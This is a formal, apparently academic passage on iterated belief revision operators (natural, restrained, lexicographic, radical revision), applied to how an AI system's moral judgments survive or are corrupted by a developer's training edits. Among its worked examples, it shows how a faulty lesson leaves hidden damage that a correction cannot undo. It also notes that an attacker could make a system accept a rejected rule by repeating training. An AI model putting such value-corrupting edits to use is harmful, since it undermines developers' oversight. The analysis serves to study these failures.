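The proposal starts from the postulate that natural revision violated in the mockery case. Booth and Meyer call it (P), and Jin and Thielscher, who arrived at it separately, call it Independence:

(P) If ¬A ∉ Bel(S ∗ B), then A ∈ Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B)

If learning B alone would not make the system reject A, then the system must hold A after learning A and then B. This requirement corrects a fault that Jin and Thielscher call implicit dependence. In the red bird example, natural revision treats the colour as depending on the species. On their analysis, someone who sees that the animal is red should also come to believe that it would be red even if it were not a bird. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates don't require this second belief.

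The matching condition on the ordering is

(PR) If A is true in v and false in w, and v ≤ w, then v <′ w

so an edit has to break every tie between a world that satisfies it and a world that violates it. To derive (PR) from (P), let B be the sentence true in v and w only. Since v is at least as plausible as w, learning B alone would not make the system reject A. By (P) the system then holds A after learning A and B, which is possible only if v has moved strictly above w. For the converse, suppose learning B alone would not make the system reject A. Then A is true in one of the most plausible B-worlds. After the edit A, (PR) places that world strictly above every B-world where A is false, so the system holds A when B follows.

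(PR) implies the conditions for C3 and C4, so Booth and Meyer replace those two postulates with (P). They call an operator admissible if it satisfies the AGM postulates, C1, C2 and (P), and produces the same ordering from logically equivalent edits. In the running example, the Darwiche–Pearl postulates left four ways to complete the ordering after the edit ¬*q*. Natural revision produces one of them, but it is not admissible because it leaves 01 and 00 tied although only 00 satisfies the edit. The other three come from restrained revision, lexicographic revision and Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator, which are all admissible.

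(P) gives a new lesson some protection from later updates but does not protect an older judgment. With the two committees, lexicographic revision lost the rule against benevolent deception at once, and the numerical operator lost it slowly.

### Counteracting edits and the definition of the rule

Booth and Meyer protect older judgments as well by limiting how far an edit can raise the worlds that satisfy it. Two edits A and B counteract in a state if the system would reject B after learning A and reject A after learning B. Edits that contradict each other always counteract, and some edits that could both be true do too.

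The two committees' findings, "if *p* then *q*" and ¬*q*, are both true in world 00. But a system that starts with the ranking 11 10 | 01 00 would move to 11 and reject the second finding if it learned the first, and would move to 10 and reject the first if it learned the second. The findings counteract because the system ranks the *p*-worlds above 00. They would not counteract in a system that ranked all four worlds equally.

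The further postulate is

(D) If A and B counteract in S, then ¬A ∈ Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B)

When the second of two counteracting edits arrives, the system gives up the first. It does not give up the older ranking that made them counteract. In terms of worlds:

(DR) If A is false in v and true in w, w is not among the most plausible A-worlds, and v < w, then v <′ w

So only the best worlds satisfying the edit, which must move to the top anyway, can overtake more plausible worlds that violate it. Of the three admissible completions, (DR) allows only the one produced by restrained revision, 10 | 11 | 00 | 01, because 11 must stay strictly above 00.

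Restrained revision is defined as follows. An edit A moves the most plausible A-worlds to the top, and for any two other worlds

v ≤′ w if and only if v < w, or v ≤ w and either A is true in v or A is false in w.

**Restrained revision is the only admissible operator that satisfies (D).**

*Proof.* The definition gives all the required conditions directly. For the converse, take two worlds outside the new top level. If A has the same value in both, C1 or C2 preserves their order. If A is true in only one of them, and that world was at least as plausible as the other, (PR) places it strictly above. If it was less plausible, (DR) keeps it below. Every pair has only one permitted order, so only one ordering is possible. ∎

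The proof also shows why Booth and Meyer call restrained revision the most conservative admissible operator. It makes only the changes that AGM and (PR) require. Lexicographic revision, at the other end of the class, makes every change that the postulates allow.

Restrained revision can also be built from two simpler rules, backwards revision followed by natural revision. Rott had complained that natural revision treats the second-to-last edit "with utter disrespect", and Booth and Meyer found that applying backwards revision first is enough to repair this. Backwards revision, which the computer scientist Odile Papini had studied, uses the edit to break ties and leaves every strict ranking alone. In effect, it revises the edit by the system's state instead of the other way round.

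Backwards revision alone violates Success. Applied to 11 | 10 | 01 00, the edit ¬*q* splits the bottom level and gives 11 | 10 | 00 | 01, but 11 stays at the top, so the system still believes *q*. Restrained revision adds a second step, natural revision by the same edit, which moves 10 to the top.

Like the other two rules, restrained revision either combines two successive edits A and B into one or ignores A. The rules differ in when they combine the edits:

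| Rule | The system combines A and B when |
|---|---|
| Natural | B is consistent with everything it holds after A |
| Restrained | B is consistent with everything it holds after A, or A is consistent with everything it would hold after B alone |
| Lexicographic | A and B are consistent with each other |

### The two committees and the new lesson

Restrained revision keeps the rule against benevolent deception through the separately compatible sequence:

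Start: 11 10 | 01 00

After "if *p* then *q*": 11 | 10 | 01 00

After ¬*q*: 10 | 11 | 00 | 01

The first finding splits the top level but leaves the bottom level tied, because the conditional is true in both 01 and 00. The second finding moves 10 to the top and breaks the tie between 00 and 01. The rule *p* is fully protected at every stage, and if the committees repeat themselves, 11 and 10 only swap places. The only difference from natural revision is that 00 ranks above 01, which can affect the system's beliefs only if a later edit rules out both *p*-worlds.

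In the new-lesson sequence, the system begins with the judgment *s*, that charging patients for missed appointments is wrong, and has no view on deception. With the value of *s* second:

Start: 11 01 | 10 00

After the lesson *p*: 11 | 01 | 10 | 00

After ¬*s*: 10 | 11 | 01 | 00

The system gives up its judgment about fees and keeps the new rule because learning *p* has already broken the tie between 10 and 00, which natural revision would have left in place.

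Restrained revision therefore passes both tests, while each of the two earlier rules failed one. Just after the lesson, however, the ordering is 11 | 01 | 10 | 00, the fragile pattern in which the system holds *p*, the new rule against deception, without fully protecting it. If the next edit had been "not both *p* and *s*", the system would have moved to 01, keeping its view about fees and rejecting the rule against deception. Lexicographic revision would have kept the rule and given up the view about fees. Restrained revision gives *s* priority only because the system held it first, regardless of which judgment is more important.

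### When the ties run out

A new lesson survives under restrained revision because it can break ties, but a system has a limited number of ties. After each edit, no level contains both worlds that satisfy the edit and worlds that violate it, and no edit creates a new tie. Once no ties remain, the backwards step changes nothing, and restrained revision coincides with natural revision. With ten basic judgments, one edit on each is enough to break every tie.

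An early mistake can therefore do lasting harm. Take the system that believes all its users are adults, and suppose its developer first teaches it by mistake that mocking a user's religion is acceptable, then corrects the error. Writing "all users are adults" first and "mockery is wrong" second:

Start: 11 10 | 01 00

After "mockery is acceptable": 10 | 11 | 00 | 01

After "mockery is wrong": 11 | 10 | 00 | 01

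After learning that some users are minors: 00 | 11 | 10 | 01

The system ends up approving of mockery, even though the developer withdrew that lesson. The mistaken lesson broke the tie between 00 and 01, the two worlds with minors among the users. The correction could not reverse that ranking, because 01 was not among the most plausible worlds that satisfy the correction. After the same edits, natural revision leaves the system with no view on mockery, and lexicographic revision leaves it with the correct view.

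Booth and Meyer prove a general version of this result, which they call property (S). Suppose the system would reject B after learning A and would also reject B after learning ¬A. Then learning A, then ¬A, then B leads to the same beliefs as learning A and then B, so learning ¬A has no effect on the final beliefs. They present (S) as one way restrained revision preserves information. In the mockery case it preserves an error, and the developer who tests the system straight after the correction finds nothing wrong.

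A developer could avoid the problem by also teaching the correction in a conditional form. After the edit "mockery is wrong", a second edit, "some users are minors, and mockery is wrong", would move 01 to the top. A third edit restoring the belief that all users are adults would leave 01 above 00. Like the roundabout repair under natural revision, this would require the system to hold a false belief temporarily.

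### Why old judgments survive: property (O)

The two committees illustrate a general guarantee, which Booth and Meyer call (O):

(O) If every edit in a sequence is consistent with Bel(S), then the system still holds everything in Bel(S) after the whole sequence.

The condition compares each edit with the system's initial beliefs, not its later ones. The edits may contradict one another, and together they may contradict the initial beliefs.

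*Proof.* Let K be everything the system holds at the start, and call the worlds where all of K is true the K-worlds. They form the top level of the starting ordering, so each ranks strictly above every other world. We show that no edit changes this. Suppose it is true before an edit A, and let *v* be a K-world and *w* any other world. There are four cases.

1. A is true in both. C1 preserves their order.
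2. A is false in both. C2 preserves their order.
3. A is true in *v* and false in *w*. By (PR), *v* stays above *w*.
4. A is false in *v* and true in *w*. Since A is consistent with K, it is true in some K-world *x*, and *x* ranks above *w*. So *w* is not among the most plausible A-worlds, and by (DR) *v* stays above *w*.

Every K-world therefore still ranks above every other world after the edit, and the same argument applies to the next one. At the end the most plausible worlds are all K-worlds, so the system holds everything in K. ∎

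The Darwiche–Pearl postulates left the fourth case open, and in that case lexicographic revision let 00 overtake 10 after the first committee's finding.

Booth and Meyer state the result only for the whole of what a system initially holds. The same induction covers any single judgment that is fully protected, and this extension is not in their paper:

**If *p* is fully protected and every edit in a sequence is compatible with *p*, then under restrained revision *p* is still fully protected after every edit.**

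*Proof.* Replace the K-worlds with the *p*-worlds. Full protection means that every *p*-world ranks strictly above every world where *p* is false, which is all that the induction assumed about K at the start. Compatibility means that each edit is true in some *p*-world, which is all that the fourth case needed. ∎

The extension applies where (O) does not. A system in the state 11 | 10 | 01 00 holds *p* and *q*. The edit ¬*q* contradicts those beliefs, so (O) guarantees nothing. But ¬*q* is true in 10, where *p* is also true, and under the extended result the rule survives. A developer who wants to protect one judgment while correcting many others needs this version, since most useful corrections contradict something the system believes.

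Restrained revision thus gives a judgment that is already fully protected the same guarantee as natural revision does. A successful correction can also gain the protection of the view it replaced, so the guarantee does not depend on age alone. Booth and Meyer show that if an edit replaces the system's beliefs with others that contradict them, and every later edit is consistent with both the old beliefs and the new ones, then the new beliefs survive and some of the old ones don't.

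### Independent sources that never add up

The most serious objection to restrained revision as a rule for moral judgments also rests on (O). Neither "if *p* then *q*" nor ¬*q* contradicts *p* on its own, so an operator that satisfies (O) keeps *p* however many independent sources supply both sentences. Booth and Meyer call this result clearly unreasonable.

Restrained revision ignores much of the evidence from repeated findings, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a person is 99 per cent confident in the rule against benevolent deception, and thinks that an independent inquiry is twice as likely to report this pair of findings if the rule is mistaken than if it is sound. Each inquiry that reports them doubles the odds against the rule, so odds that began at 99 to 1 in its favour are 128 to 99 against it after seven inquiries. After a hundred, she would have no reasonable doubt that the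 rule was wrong. Under restrained revision, a hundred inquiries leave the system in the same state as one, apart from whether 11 or 10 is on top.

If a single inquiry reported both findings in one sentence, "if *p* then *q*, and not *q*", that edit would be true only in world 00. It would contradict *p*, so by Success the system would reject the rule at once. One combined report therefore has more effect than a hundred inquiries that each report the two findings separately, and it is hard to think of a moral reason for this difference.

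If all the pairs come from one source, Booth and Meyer would expect the same result as from hearing the pair once. Keeping the older belief can then be reasonable, as in the wildlife park example. So the strength of the objection depends on how the edits came about. It is weak for a developer who reuses the same training material every few months, but strong for one who consults a new ethics committee each time.

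### The murder case

Darwiche and Pearl had considered (D) in their own paper and rejected it because of an example. An investigator believes that exactly one of two people, John and Mary, committed a murder. She receives persuasive evidence that John is the murderer, and then persuasive evidence that Mary is. Darwiche and Pearl think she should conclude that both were involved. With John first and Mary second, restrained revision gives:

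Start: 10 01 | 11 00

After the evidence against John: 10 | 01 | 11 | 00

After the evidence against Mary: 01 | 10 | 11 | 00

The investigator now believes that Mary did it and John did not. Before the second piece of evidence she believed the reverse, and she has received no evidence in John's favour. Under lexicographic revision she would instead move to 11 and believe that both are guilty.

Booth and Meyer reply that Darwiche and Pearl's verdict depends on giving more recent information precedence over older information, which would be a mistake in the wildlife park case. The two cases have the same form, because in each an initial belief is compatible with either edit alone but not with both together. If (D) is wrong about the murder because it keeps the belief that there was only one killer, it should also be wrong about the park, where it keeps the belief that the creature is red. Booth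 and Meyer think (D) is right to keep the belief about the creature.

The reply shows that the example can't refute (D) for every case, but it doesn't make the verdict about the murder any more plausible. Even with the same ordering, what the investigator should believe depends largely on why she thought there was only one killer. If a camera showed one person entering and leaving the house, she should keep that belief and doubt one of the two pieces of evidence, though she has little reason to doubt the older piece in particular. If she only assumed it because most murderers act alone, she should drop it.

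Darwiche and Pearl's own operator does not produce their verdict either. If 10 and 01 start at rank 0 and the other two worlds start at rank 1, then 01 and 11 share rank 0 after both edits, so the investigator is sure of Mary's guilt and has no view about John's. If 11 instead starts at rank 2 or higher, the investigator concludes that John is innocent, as (D) requires.

### Changing the operator from one edit to the next

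Booth and Meyer conclude from such examples that an agent need not, and usually should not, use the same operator for every revision. The right choice depends on the context, the strength of the beliefs at stake, and the source of the information. They recommend the class of admissible operators without claiming that restrained revision is the best of them.

Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, give a reason why no fixed rule of this kind will do. Someone hears that his friends Pam and Sam are invited to a party, and believes that neither will go because it is too far out of town. He then learns that Pam is going, and after that he learns that Sam is going. If the two friends have never met, he should go on believing that Pam will be there. If he is convinced that they dislike each other and avoid the same parties, he may reasonably decide that Pam has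 made other plans. With Pam first and Sam second, the ordering in both versions is

00 | 10 01 | 11

because in both he would respond in the same way to any single piece of news about the two of them. Restrained revision takes him to 10 | 00 | 01 | 11 and then to 01 | 10 | 00 | 11, so he concludes that Pam is staying away. That suits the friends who dislike each other and not the ones who have never met. Lexicographic revision has him expect both friends in either version. Booth and Chandler trace the difference to whether he regards Sam's attendance as evidence about Pam's, which the ordering does not record. They infer that a state must contain more than an ordering of worlds.

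Moral judgments can differ in the same way. A finding about deathbed falsehoods may count against the general rule or only mark an exception to it, depending on what someone thinks the rule is based on. Two people may rank the four worlds identically and still disagree about the rule's basis.

The protection theorem assumes that every edit in the sequence goes through restrained revision, so it doesn't cover a sequence in which the developer switches operators. If the developer processes the first committee's finding lexicographically, because the committee seemed especially reliable, the ordering becomes 11 | 01 00 | 10. Restrained revision by ¬*q* then gives 00 | 11 | 01 | 10, and the system rejects the rule, which would have kept its full protection if the first revision had also been restrained.

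### Richer states and the regress

If the operator varies, something has to determine which one applies at each step. Booth and Meyer suggest adding structure to the state to determine the next ordering, much as the theory had earlier moved from belief sets to orderings. But the new structure must also change, and there is not yet a rule for how. Booth and Meyer acknowledge this regress and conjecture that at some level the constraints will leave only one possibility, though they say only further research can settle it.

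Booth and Meyer (2011), in *How to Revise a Total Preorder*, give every world two positions in a single ranking, one for favourable circumstances and a less plausible one for unfavourable circumstances. They picture the two positions as the ends of a stick. After an edit, worlds that satisfy it take their favourable positions and the rest take their unfavourable ones. These positions determine the new ordering.

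This procedure may leave at the top a world that violates the edit, in which case the system does not accept it. Booth and Chandler restore Success by applying natural revision as a final step, and call the results proper ordinal interval operators, all of which are admissible. They include restrained revision, where sticks on different levels never overlap, and lexicographic revision, where every favourable position comes before every unfavourable one.

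Under the operators between these two, protection depends on distance. In the running example, suppose the favourable positions of 11 and 10 are at 0, those of 01 and 00 are at 5, and all the sticks have the same length. The first committee's finding, "if *p* then *q*", is false only in 10, so 10 moves to the far end of its stick.

| Length of the sticks | Where 10 stands after "if *p* then *q*" | Held once ¬*q* follows |
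|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 | Above 01 and 00 | *p*, ¬*q* |
| Exactly 5 | Level with 01 and 00 | ¬*q*, no view on *p* |
| More than 5 | Below 01 and 00 | ¬*p*, ¬*q* |

With medium-length sticks, an edit can overturn a slight preference but not a strong one. A developer could protect the rule against benevolent deception by leaving a wide gap below the *p*-worlds, and still let new lessons override less important older judgments. Neither restrained nor lexicographic revision allows both.

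The structure also constrains how the effects of different edits to the same state relate to each other. In Booth and Chandler's family, if learning A would not lift a certain A-world above a rival where A is false, then no other edit lifts it above that rival either, unless that edit makes the A-world one of the most plausible worlds of all. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates impose no such constraint, since they compare only the orderings before and after one edit.

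But the table covers only one change of ordering. The sticks determine how the worlds are ranked after the first finding, but not where the new sticks begin and end, so the result of a third edit is again undetermined. Booth and Meyer remark that the problem of iterated revision has re-emerged "one level up". They propose conditions for revising the sticks and construct an operator to show that the conditions are consistent. Without a rule that fixes how the sticks change, nobody can prove that a gap of a given width protects *p* through fifty edits.

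Bounded revision, in which each edit comes with a reference sentence, avoids the regress because the developer decides with each edit how firmly the system accepts the lesson, so nothing in the state has to determine it. Rott grants that there is still no general method for deciding when to apply which operation. For the lesson that mockery is wrong, bounded revision can produce natural revision's 11 | 10 | 01 00, which leaves the lesson weak, or 11 | 01 | 10 | 00, which weakens the older belief about users. But no reference sentence yields restrained revision's 11 | 10 | 01 | 00, which keeps both the new lesson and the older belief's protection.

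## Edits that contradict a protected judgment

Natural and restrained revision keep a fully protected judgment through any number of compatible edits, but none of the operators compared so far can keep a judgment *p* through the edit ¬*p*. For example, a hospital's advisory system may have a rule against deceiving patients for their own good, and a badly prepared training run may then teach it that such deception is acceptable.

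### The argument from Success

The argument takes four steps.

1. After the edit ¬*p*, the system holds ¬*p*, by Success.
2. ¬*p* is not a contradiction, so by Consistency the system's new judgments are consistent.
3. A consistent set of judgments that contains ¬*p* does not contain *p*.
4. The system therefore no longer holds *p*.

The entrenchment of *p* plays no part in these steps. To process the edit, an operator selects the most plausible worlds where *p* is false by comparing those worlds only with one another, so it doesn't matter whether the first of them is on the second level or the five-hundredth. Under Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator, a single edit removes a rule with a firmness of 1,000 just as it removes a rule with a firmness of 1. The argument also applies to any edit that implies ¬*p*, such as "neither *p* nor *q*".

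Anyone who wants *p* to survive the edit ¬*p* has to give up Success. Giving up Consistency instead would let the system hold both *p* and ¬*p*, but it would then hold every other sentence too, since a belief set contains all its own consequences.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, question Success, which almost every theory of belief change includes. They think Success is reasonable if a sentence counts as an edit only after the agent accepts it, but an agent can observe something without accepting it. In their example, a scientist believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy book and a very light one from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial probably won't change her mind, but repeated trials may.

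In the hospital case, the developer observes a committee's report that benevolent deception is acceptable, and she can weigh it against the rule. If she then trains the system on the report and the training works, the system has accepted ¬*p*, so Success is true almost by definition. The rule's protection against ¬*p* then depends on how she decides which reports to turn into edits, and a plausibility ordering doesn't represent that decision.

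Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic has explicit operators for belief and for revision. In *DDL as an “Internalization” of Dynamic Belief Revision*, Baltag, Fiutek and Smets argue that a correct version of the full logic must give up the Success postulate for dynamic revision. Operators that may refuse an edit, such as the semi-revision listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can keep *p* when the edit is ¬*p*, but they may also refuse correct edits.

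### What teaching the judgment again restores

If Success stays, the system will lose *p*, and the developer's concern is how completely she can restore it. Let the system start with *p* fully protected and *q* held as well. The faulty run teaches ¬*p*, the developer teaches *p* again, and an ordinary correction follows, "not both *p* and *q*". Natural and restrained revision give the same orderings:

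Start: 11 | 10 | 01 | 00

After ¬*p*: 01 | 11 | 10 | 00

After *p*: 11 | 01 | 10 | 00

After "not both *p* and *q*": 01 | 11 | 10 | 00

Lexicographic revision gives:

Start: 11 | 10 | 01 | 00

After ¬*p*: 01 | 00 | 11 | 10

After *p*: 11 | 10 | 01 | 00

After "not both *p* and *q*": 10 | 01 | 00 | 11

These sequences and the other worked orderings below are calculated here from the operators' definitions, not taken from the literature. Under natural and restrained revision, the last edit removes the rule, even though the edit is compatible with the rule and would not have removed it before the faulty run. Lexicographic revision restores the original ordering exactly, so the last edit removes the verdict on the deathbed instead.

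The developer would not find the difference by checking what the system holds after the repair. Since *p* contradicts ¬*p*, C2 requires the system to hold whatever it would have held without the faulty run, which is *p* and *q* in all three cases. Daniel Lehmann proposed a related postulate, which Friedman and Halpern call I7. After the edits ¬A and A, it lets the system hold only what follows from its earlier judgments together with A. I7 follows from C2 and Inclusion. Both C2 and I7 concern only what the system holds at that moment, so a system can satisfy them while 01 stands above 10. To find the damage, the developer would have to ask a conditional question, such as which judgment the system would keep if *p* and *q* could not both be right.

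How much protection returns depends, rather surprisingly, on what else the system believes.

**Suppose *p* is fully protected and the system receives ¬*p* and then *p*. Under natural or restrained revision, *p* is fully protected again exactly when the system originally held nothing beyond *p* and its consequences.**

*Proof.* Full protection puts all the levels of *p*-worlds above all the levels where *p* is false. The edit ¬*p* lifts the best of the lower levels to the top. Restrained revision has no further ties to break, since no level contains both kinds of world. The edit *p* then lifts only the first level of *p*-worlds. If that was the only level of *p*-worlds, every *p*-world is back on top. If there was a second, it now stands below worlds where *p* is false. The *p*-worlds formed a single level exactly when all of them were among the most plausible, which means that the system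 held only *p* and what follows from it. ∎

The standing example, 11 10 | 01 00, therefore recovers completely, but a system with views on many other matters does not, even if those views are unrelated to deception. For example, a firm opinion about appointment fees is enough to split the *p*-worlds into two levels.

### Repeating the lesson, and repairing it piece by piece

Further updates with *p* do not change the fragile ordering 11 | 01 | 10 | 00 under natural revision. They do not change it under restrained revision either, because the ordering has no ties left to break.

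Friedman and Halpern describe almost exactly this situation when arguing against I4, another of Lehmann's postulates, which states that an edit the system already holds makes no difference to anything that follows. They imagine an agent who believes *p* and *q*, and believes *q* more strongly. If she learns that the two are not both true, she gives up *p*. If someone first tells her *p* again, they find it quite possible that she would give up *q* instead, because the reminder has made *p* more important to her. Under lexicographic revision she does give up *q*, even if the reminder only repeats the old lesson.

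The roundabout repair that worked under natural revision also works under restrained revision. Revising by "*p* and not *q*" and then by "*p* and *q*" turns 11 | 01 | 10 | 00 back into 11 | 10 | 01 | 00. With ten basic judgments and no ties, such a repair takes 512 edits, compared with one under lexicographic revision.

The numerical operator lies between these results. If the four worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 start at ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, then ¬*p* followed by *p* leaves them at 0, 1, 1 and 2. Worlds 10 and 01 are now tied, so after "not both *p* and *q*" the system neither accepts nor rejects the rule. The same two edits always reduce the firmness of *p* to 1, whether it was 2 or 1,000 before. In the version of the operator used earlier, each further edit by *p* adds a rank, so repetition can rebuild the firmness. In Friedman and Halpern's version, an edit that the system already believes changes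 no ranks, so the firmness stays at 1. They ask why an agent should believe something with only minimal firmness just after learning it, and find no good answer in Darwiche and Pearl's postulates.

Lexicographic revision repairs a lapse easily because it fully protects every new edit, including a faulty one. Natural and restrained revision make repair harder, but they also protect a faulty edit less. Suppose that before the developer notices the faulty run, the system receives the seemingly unrelated correction ¬*q*. Under natural and restrained revision, it moves from 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 to 10 | 01 | 11 | 00 and holds *p* again without anyone having retaught it. Under lexicographic revision, it moves from 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 to a state with 00 on top and still rejects *p*, and no single edit compatible with ¬*p* could restore it.

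A developer who can choose an operator for each edit, as Booth and Meyer recommend, can avoid part of this trade-off by using lexicographic revision for restatements of *p* and natural revision for everything else. After the faulty run, one restatement of *p* turns 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 back into 11 | 10 | 01 | 00. The persistence theorem for natural revision then applies again, so *p* keeps its full protection through all later compatible edits. However, someone has to single out *p* for special treatment, and nothing in the ordering justifies choosing *p* over the judgment learned in the faulty run.

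### Complete reversal

Edits that contradict *p* can do more than remove it temporarily. Liberatore studied which states each operator can reach, and he calls an operator damascan if it can turn any ordering into its exact opposite through some sequence of edits. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision are all damascan.

His proof supplies a recipe. Take the ordering to be reached and teach its levels one at a time, starting with the last. Each edit is true in exactly the worlds of one level. It lifts those worlds above everything taught before, so the new ordering builds up from the bottom. On four worlds:

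Start: 11 | 10 | 01 | 00

After "*p* and *q*": 11 | 10 | 01 | 00

After "*p* and not *q*": 10 | 11 | 01 | 00

After "*q* and not *p*": 01 | 10 | 11 | 00

After "neither *p* nor *q*": 00 | 01 | 10 | 11

The first edit has no effect in this case because 11 is already on top. The three operators agree at every step because the worlds that satisfy each edit all lie on one level of the ordering before it. These worlds are therefore all equally plausible, and every operator moves them all to the top.

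At the end, ¬*p* is fully protected. This does not conflict with the proofs that natural and restrained revision preserve full protection, because those proofs assume that every edit is compatible with *p*. The first two edits imply *p* and leave it fully protected, but the third contradicts it. Under either operator, any sequence that reverses the ordering must contain at least one edit that contradicts *p*, since otherwise *p* would still be fully protected.

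Lexicographic revision comes with no such guarantee, and it can reverse the same ordering without any edit that contradicts *p*:

After ¬*q*: 10 | 00 | 11 | 01

After "if *p* then *q*": 00 | 11 | 01 | 10

After "not both *p* and *q*": 00 | 01 | 10 | 11

A developer who screened each edit for conflicts with the rule would accept all three. Under natural or restrained revision, the same edits only swap 11 and 10.

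The operators also differ in how many edits they need to reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a system has ten basic judgments and ranks all 1,024 worlds without ties. Natural revision lifts only one world per edit, and two worlds that are never lifted keep their old order, so it needs 1,023 edits. Restrained revision needs the same number. Lexicographic revision needs only ten, because each edit can sort all the worlds into two halves. Liberatore suggests that the number of edits may help to decide whether an operator suits an application, since a complete change of mind can reasonably take many edits but a minor one should not. He also regards total reversal as rare in practice. A change of mind on one subject is more common, and he leaves open which operators can limit a reversal to one subject.

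### Ties that no edit can restore

These operators can put the worlds in any strict order, but they never merge levels, so once they rank two worlds at different levels, those worlds never tie again.

A faulty lesson can therefore leave a trace that no repair removes. Suppose the system starts with 11 10 | 01 00, and a faulty run teaches "*q* and not *p*". The developer then teaches *p* again:

After "*q* and not *p*": 01 | 11 10 | 00

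After *p*: 11 10 | 01 | 00

All three operators give these orderings. The rule is fully protected, and the system has no view on the deathbed case, as at the start. But 01 and 00 are no longer tied, so if the developer later finds good reason to teach ¬*p*, the system will also come to hold *q*, only because of a lesson she withdrew long before.

Other operators can merge levels. Very radical revision keeps the order among the worlds that satisfy an edit and puts all the rest together on one level below them. Starting from 11 | 10 | 01 | 00, the edits ¬*p* and *p* produce

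01 | 00 | 11 10, and then 11 10 | 01 00

so *p* regains full protection, but the system no longer has its view on the deathbed case. Liberatore shows that this operator can reach every ordering except the one in which all worlds tie.

That last limit follows from Success. Suppose an edit A leaves all worlds tied. Then they are all on the top level, so A is true in all of them by Success, which makes A a tautology. If the operator also leaves the ordering unchanged when the edit is a tautology, all the worlds must have been tied already. An operator with these two properties can therefore replace a system's opinions but can never remove them all.

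### Infinite ranks and radical revision

To rule out losing *p*, a developer would have to make it irrevocable. Friedman and Halpern allow a ranking function to give a world the rank ∞, which marks it as impossible. Spohn had refused to allow this because, for philosophical reasons, he did not want any world to count as impossible.

If 01 and 00 have rank ∞, no finite addition or subtraction changes their rank. The two committees' findings, which gradually wore down *p* under the numerical operator, then have no effect on it. Ruling out 01 and 00 also protects *p* under lexicographic revision, where the two findings would otherwise remove it at once. With only 11 and 10 possible, "if *p* then *q*" gives 11 | 10, and ¬*q* then gives 10 | 11.

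Spohn's rule is defined only for edits with a finite rank. Because the edit ¬*p* now has rank ∞, the rule specifies neither a new state nor a rejection of the edit, so whoever builds the system must decide what happens.

Friedman and Halpern describe a setting in which this is reasonable. The agent has reliable sensors and treats what she observes as knowledge, which they compare to giving an observation probability 1 and conditioning on it. Since everything she observes is true, her observations never contradict what she already knows, and the sequence *p*, ¬*p* cannot occur. Moral lessons from a developer don't meet that condition, because the developer may be wrong. In the faulty training run, a lesson did contradict an earlier one.

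Making *p* irrevocable also makes every consequence of *p* irrevocable, including judgments that nobody meant to fix. If the developer later makes "if *p* then *q*" irrevocable as well, world 10 becomes impossible and the verdict on the deathbed can never change either. With ten basic judgments, making one irrevocable rules out 512 of the 1,024 worlds, and each further judgment made irrevocable halves the number left. Once all ten are irrevocable, only one world remains, and no edit can change anything the system holds. Even while several worlds remain, the system can never accept both committees' findings together, however many independent inquiries support them.

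To correct an irrevocable *p*, someone must therefore change the state by means other than an edit, such as by restoring a copy made before *p* became irrevocable. They would then have to reteach every lesson taught since that copy was made.

Radical revision makes every edit irrevocable in this way, or is meant to. Liberatore describes it as rejecting everything that contradicts the edit and treating the worlds on the lowest level as impossible for good, whatever later edits may be. His formal definition has a different consequence. An edit that is true only in worlds on the lowest level makes all the worlds tie. For the rule against benevolent deception, the steps are:

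Start: 11 | 10 | 01 | 00

After *p*: 11 | 10 | 01 00

After ¬*p*: 11 10 01 00

After ¬*p* again: 01 00 | 11 10

The first attempt to teach ¬*p* fails, which violates Success, and it also erases every judgment the system had. The second attempt succeeds and moves the *p*-worlds to where the ¬*p*-worlds used to be. An attacker or a careless developer could therefore make the system accept ¬*p* by running the same training twice.

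Under this definition, even edits compatible with *p* can remove it. After *p*, revising by the first committee's finding, "if *p* then *q*", gives 11 | 10 01 00, because radical revision also treats the world that violates the finding as impossible. The second finding, ¬*q*, is then true only on the lowest level, so revising by it makes all four worlds tie again. The system loses the rule, the first finding and the verdict on the deathbed, and does not accept ¬*q*. Natural revision would have given up only the first finding and the verdict that came with it.

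## When the protected judgment is mistaken

Natural and restrained revision keep the rule against benevolent deception no matter how many reports the two committees send. This is good if the rule is sound, but both committees may be right. Their findings, "if *p* then *q*" and ¬*q*, together imply ¬*p*. In that case the rule is mistaken, and more correct reports will not lead the system to give it up.

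Such failures can be studied with formal learning theory, which deals with how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Formal Learning Theory*). In *The Learning Power of Belief Revision* (1998), Kelly applied the theory to revision rules from Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others. He found that an agent's ability to reach true beliefs depends sharply on the details of the rule it uses.

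### Learning from a stream of correct edits

*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) defines the test using a set of worlds, one of which is correct, and a list of possible edits. The system receives an endless stream of edits from the list. Every edit in the stream is true in the correct world, and every listed edit that is true there eventually appears. The system identifies the correct world in the limit if, from some point on, that world is alone on the top level.

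A rule learns a set of worlds if some starting ordering lets it identify the correct world, whichever one in the set that is, on every such stream. A rule is universal if it learns every set that at least one method can learn.

Suppose the committees' two findings are the only possible edits. They can't distinguish 01 from 11, since only the first finding is true in either world, so leave 01 out. The stream then depends on which of the other three worlds is correct:

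| Correct world | Edits in the stream |
|---|---|
| 11 | Only "if *p* then *q*" |
| 10 | Only ¬*q* |
| 00 | Both |

Lexicographic revision learns this set from the ordering 11 | 10 | 00. If only one finding ever arrives, the system settles on 11 or 10 accordingly. If both arrive, it moves to 00:

After "if *p* then *q*": 11 | 00 | 10

After ¬*q*: 00 | 10 | 11

Further reports leave 00 ranked highest, because both findings are true there. Conditioning also succeeds, by deleting every world where an edit is false. Baltag and colleagues prove that both rules are universal.

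The theorem guarantees only that a suitable starting ordering exists. If 11 is correct but the system starts with 00 on top, 00 stays on top under lexicographic revision, because the one finding that arrives is true in both worlds. Lexicographic revision can therefore also preserve a mistake forever, in this case the rejection of *p*.

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) identifies the suitable orderings, which are the same for conditioning and lexicographic revision. For each world there must be a finite set of edits, all true in it, such that any other world where they are all true is strictly less plausible. With the two committees, 11 and 10 must both rank above 00, so a suitable ordering starts with *p* fully protected, even though *p* may be mistaken.

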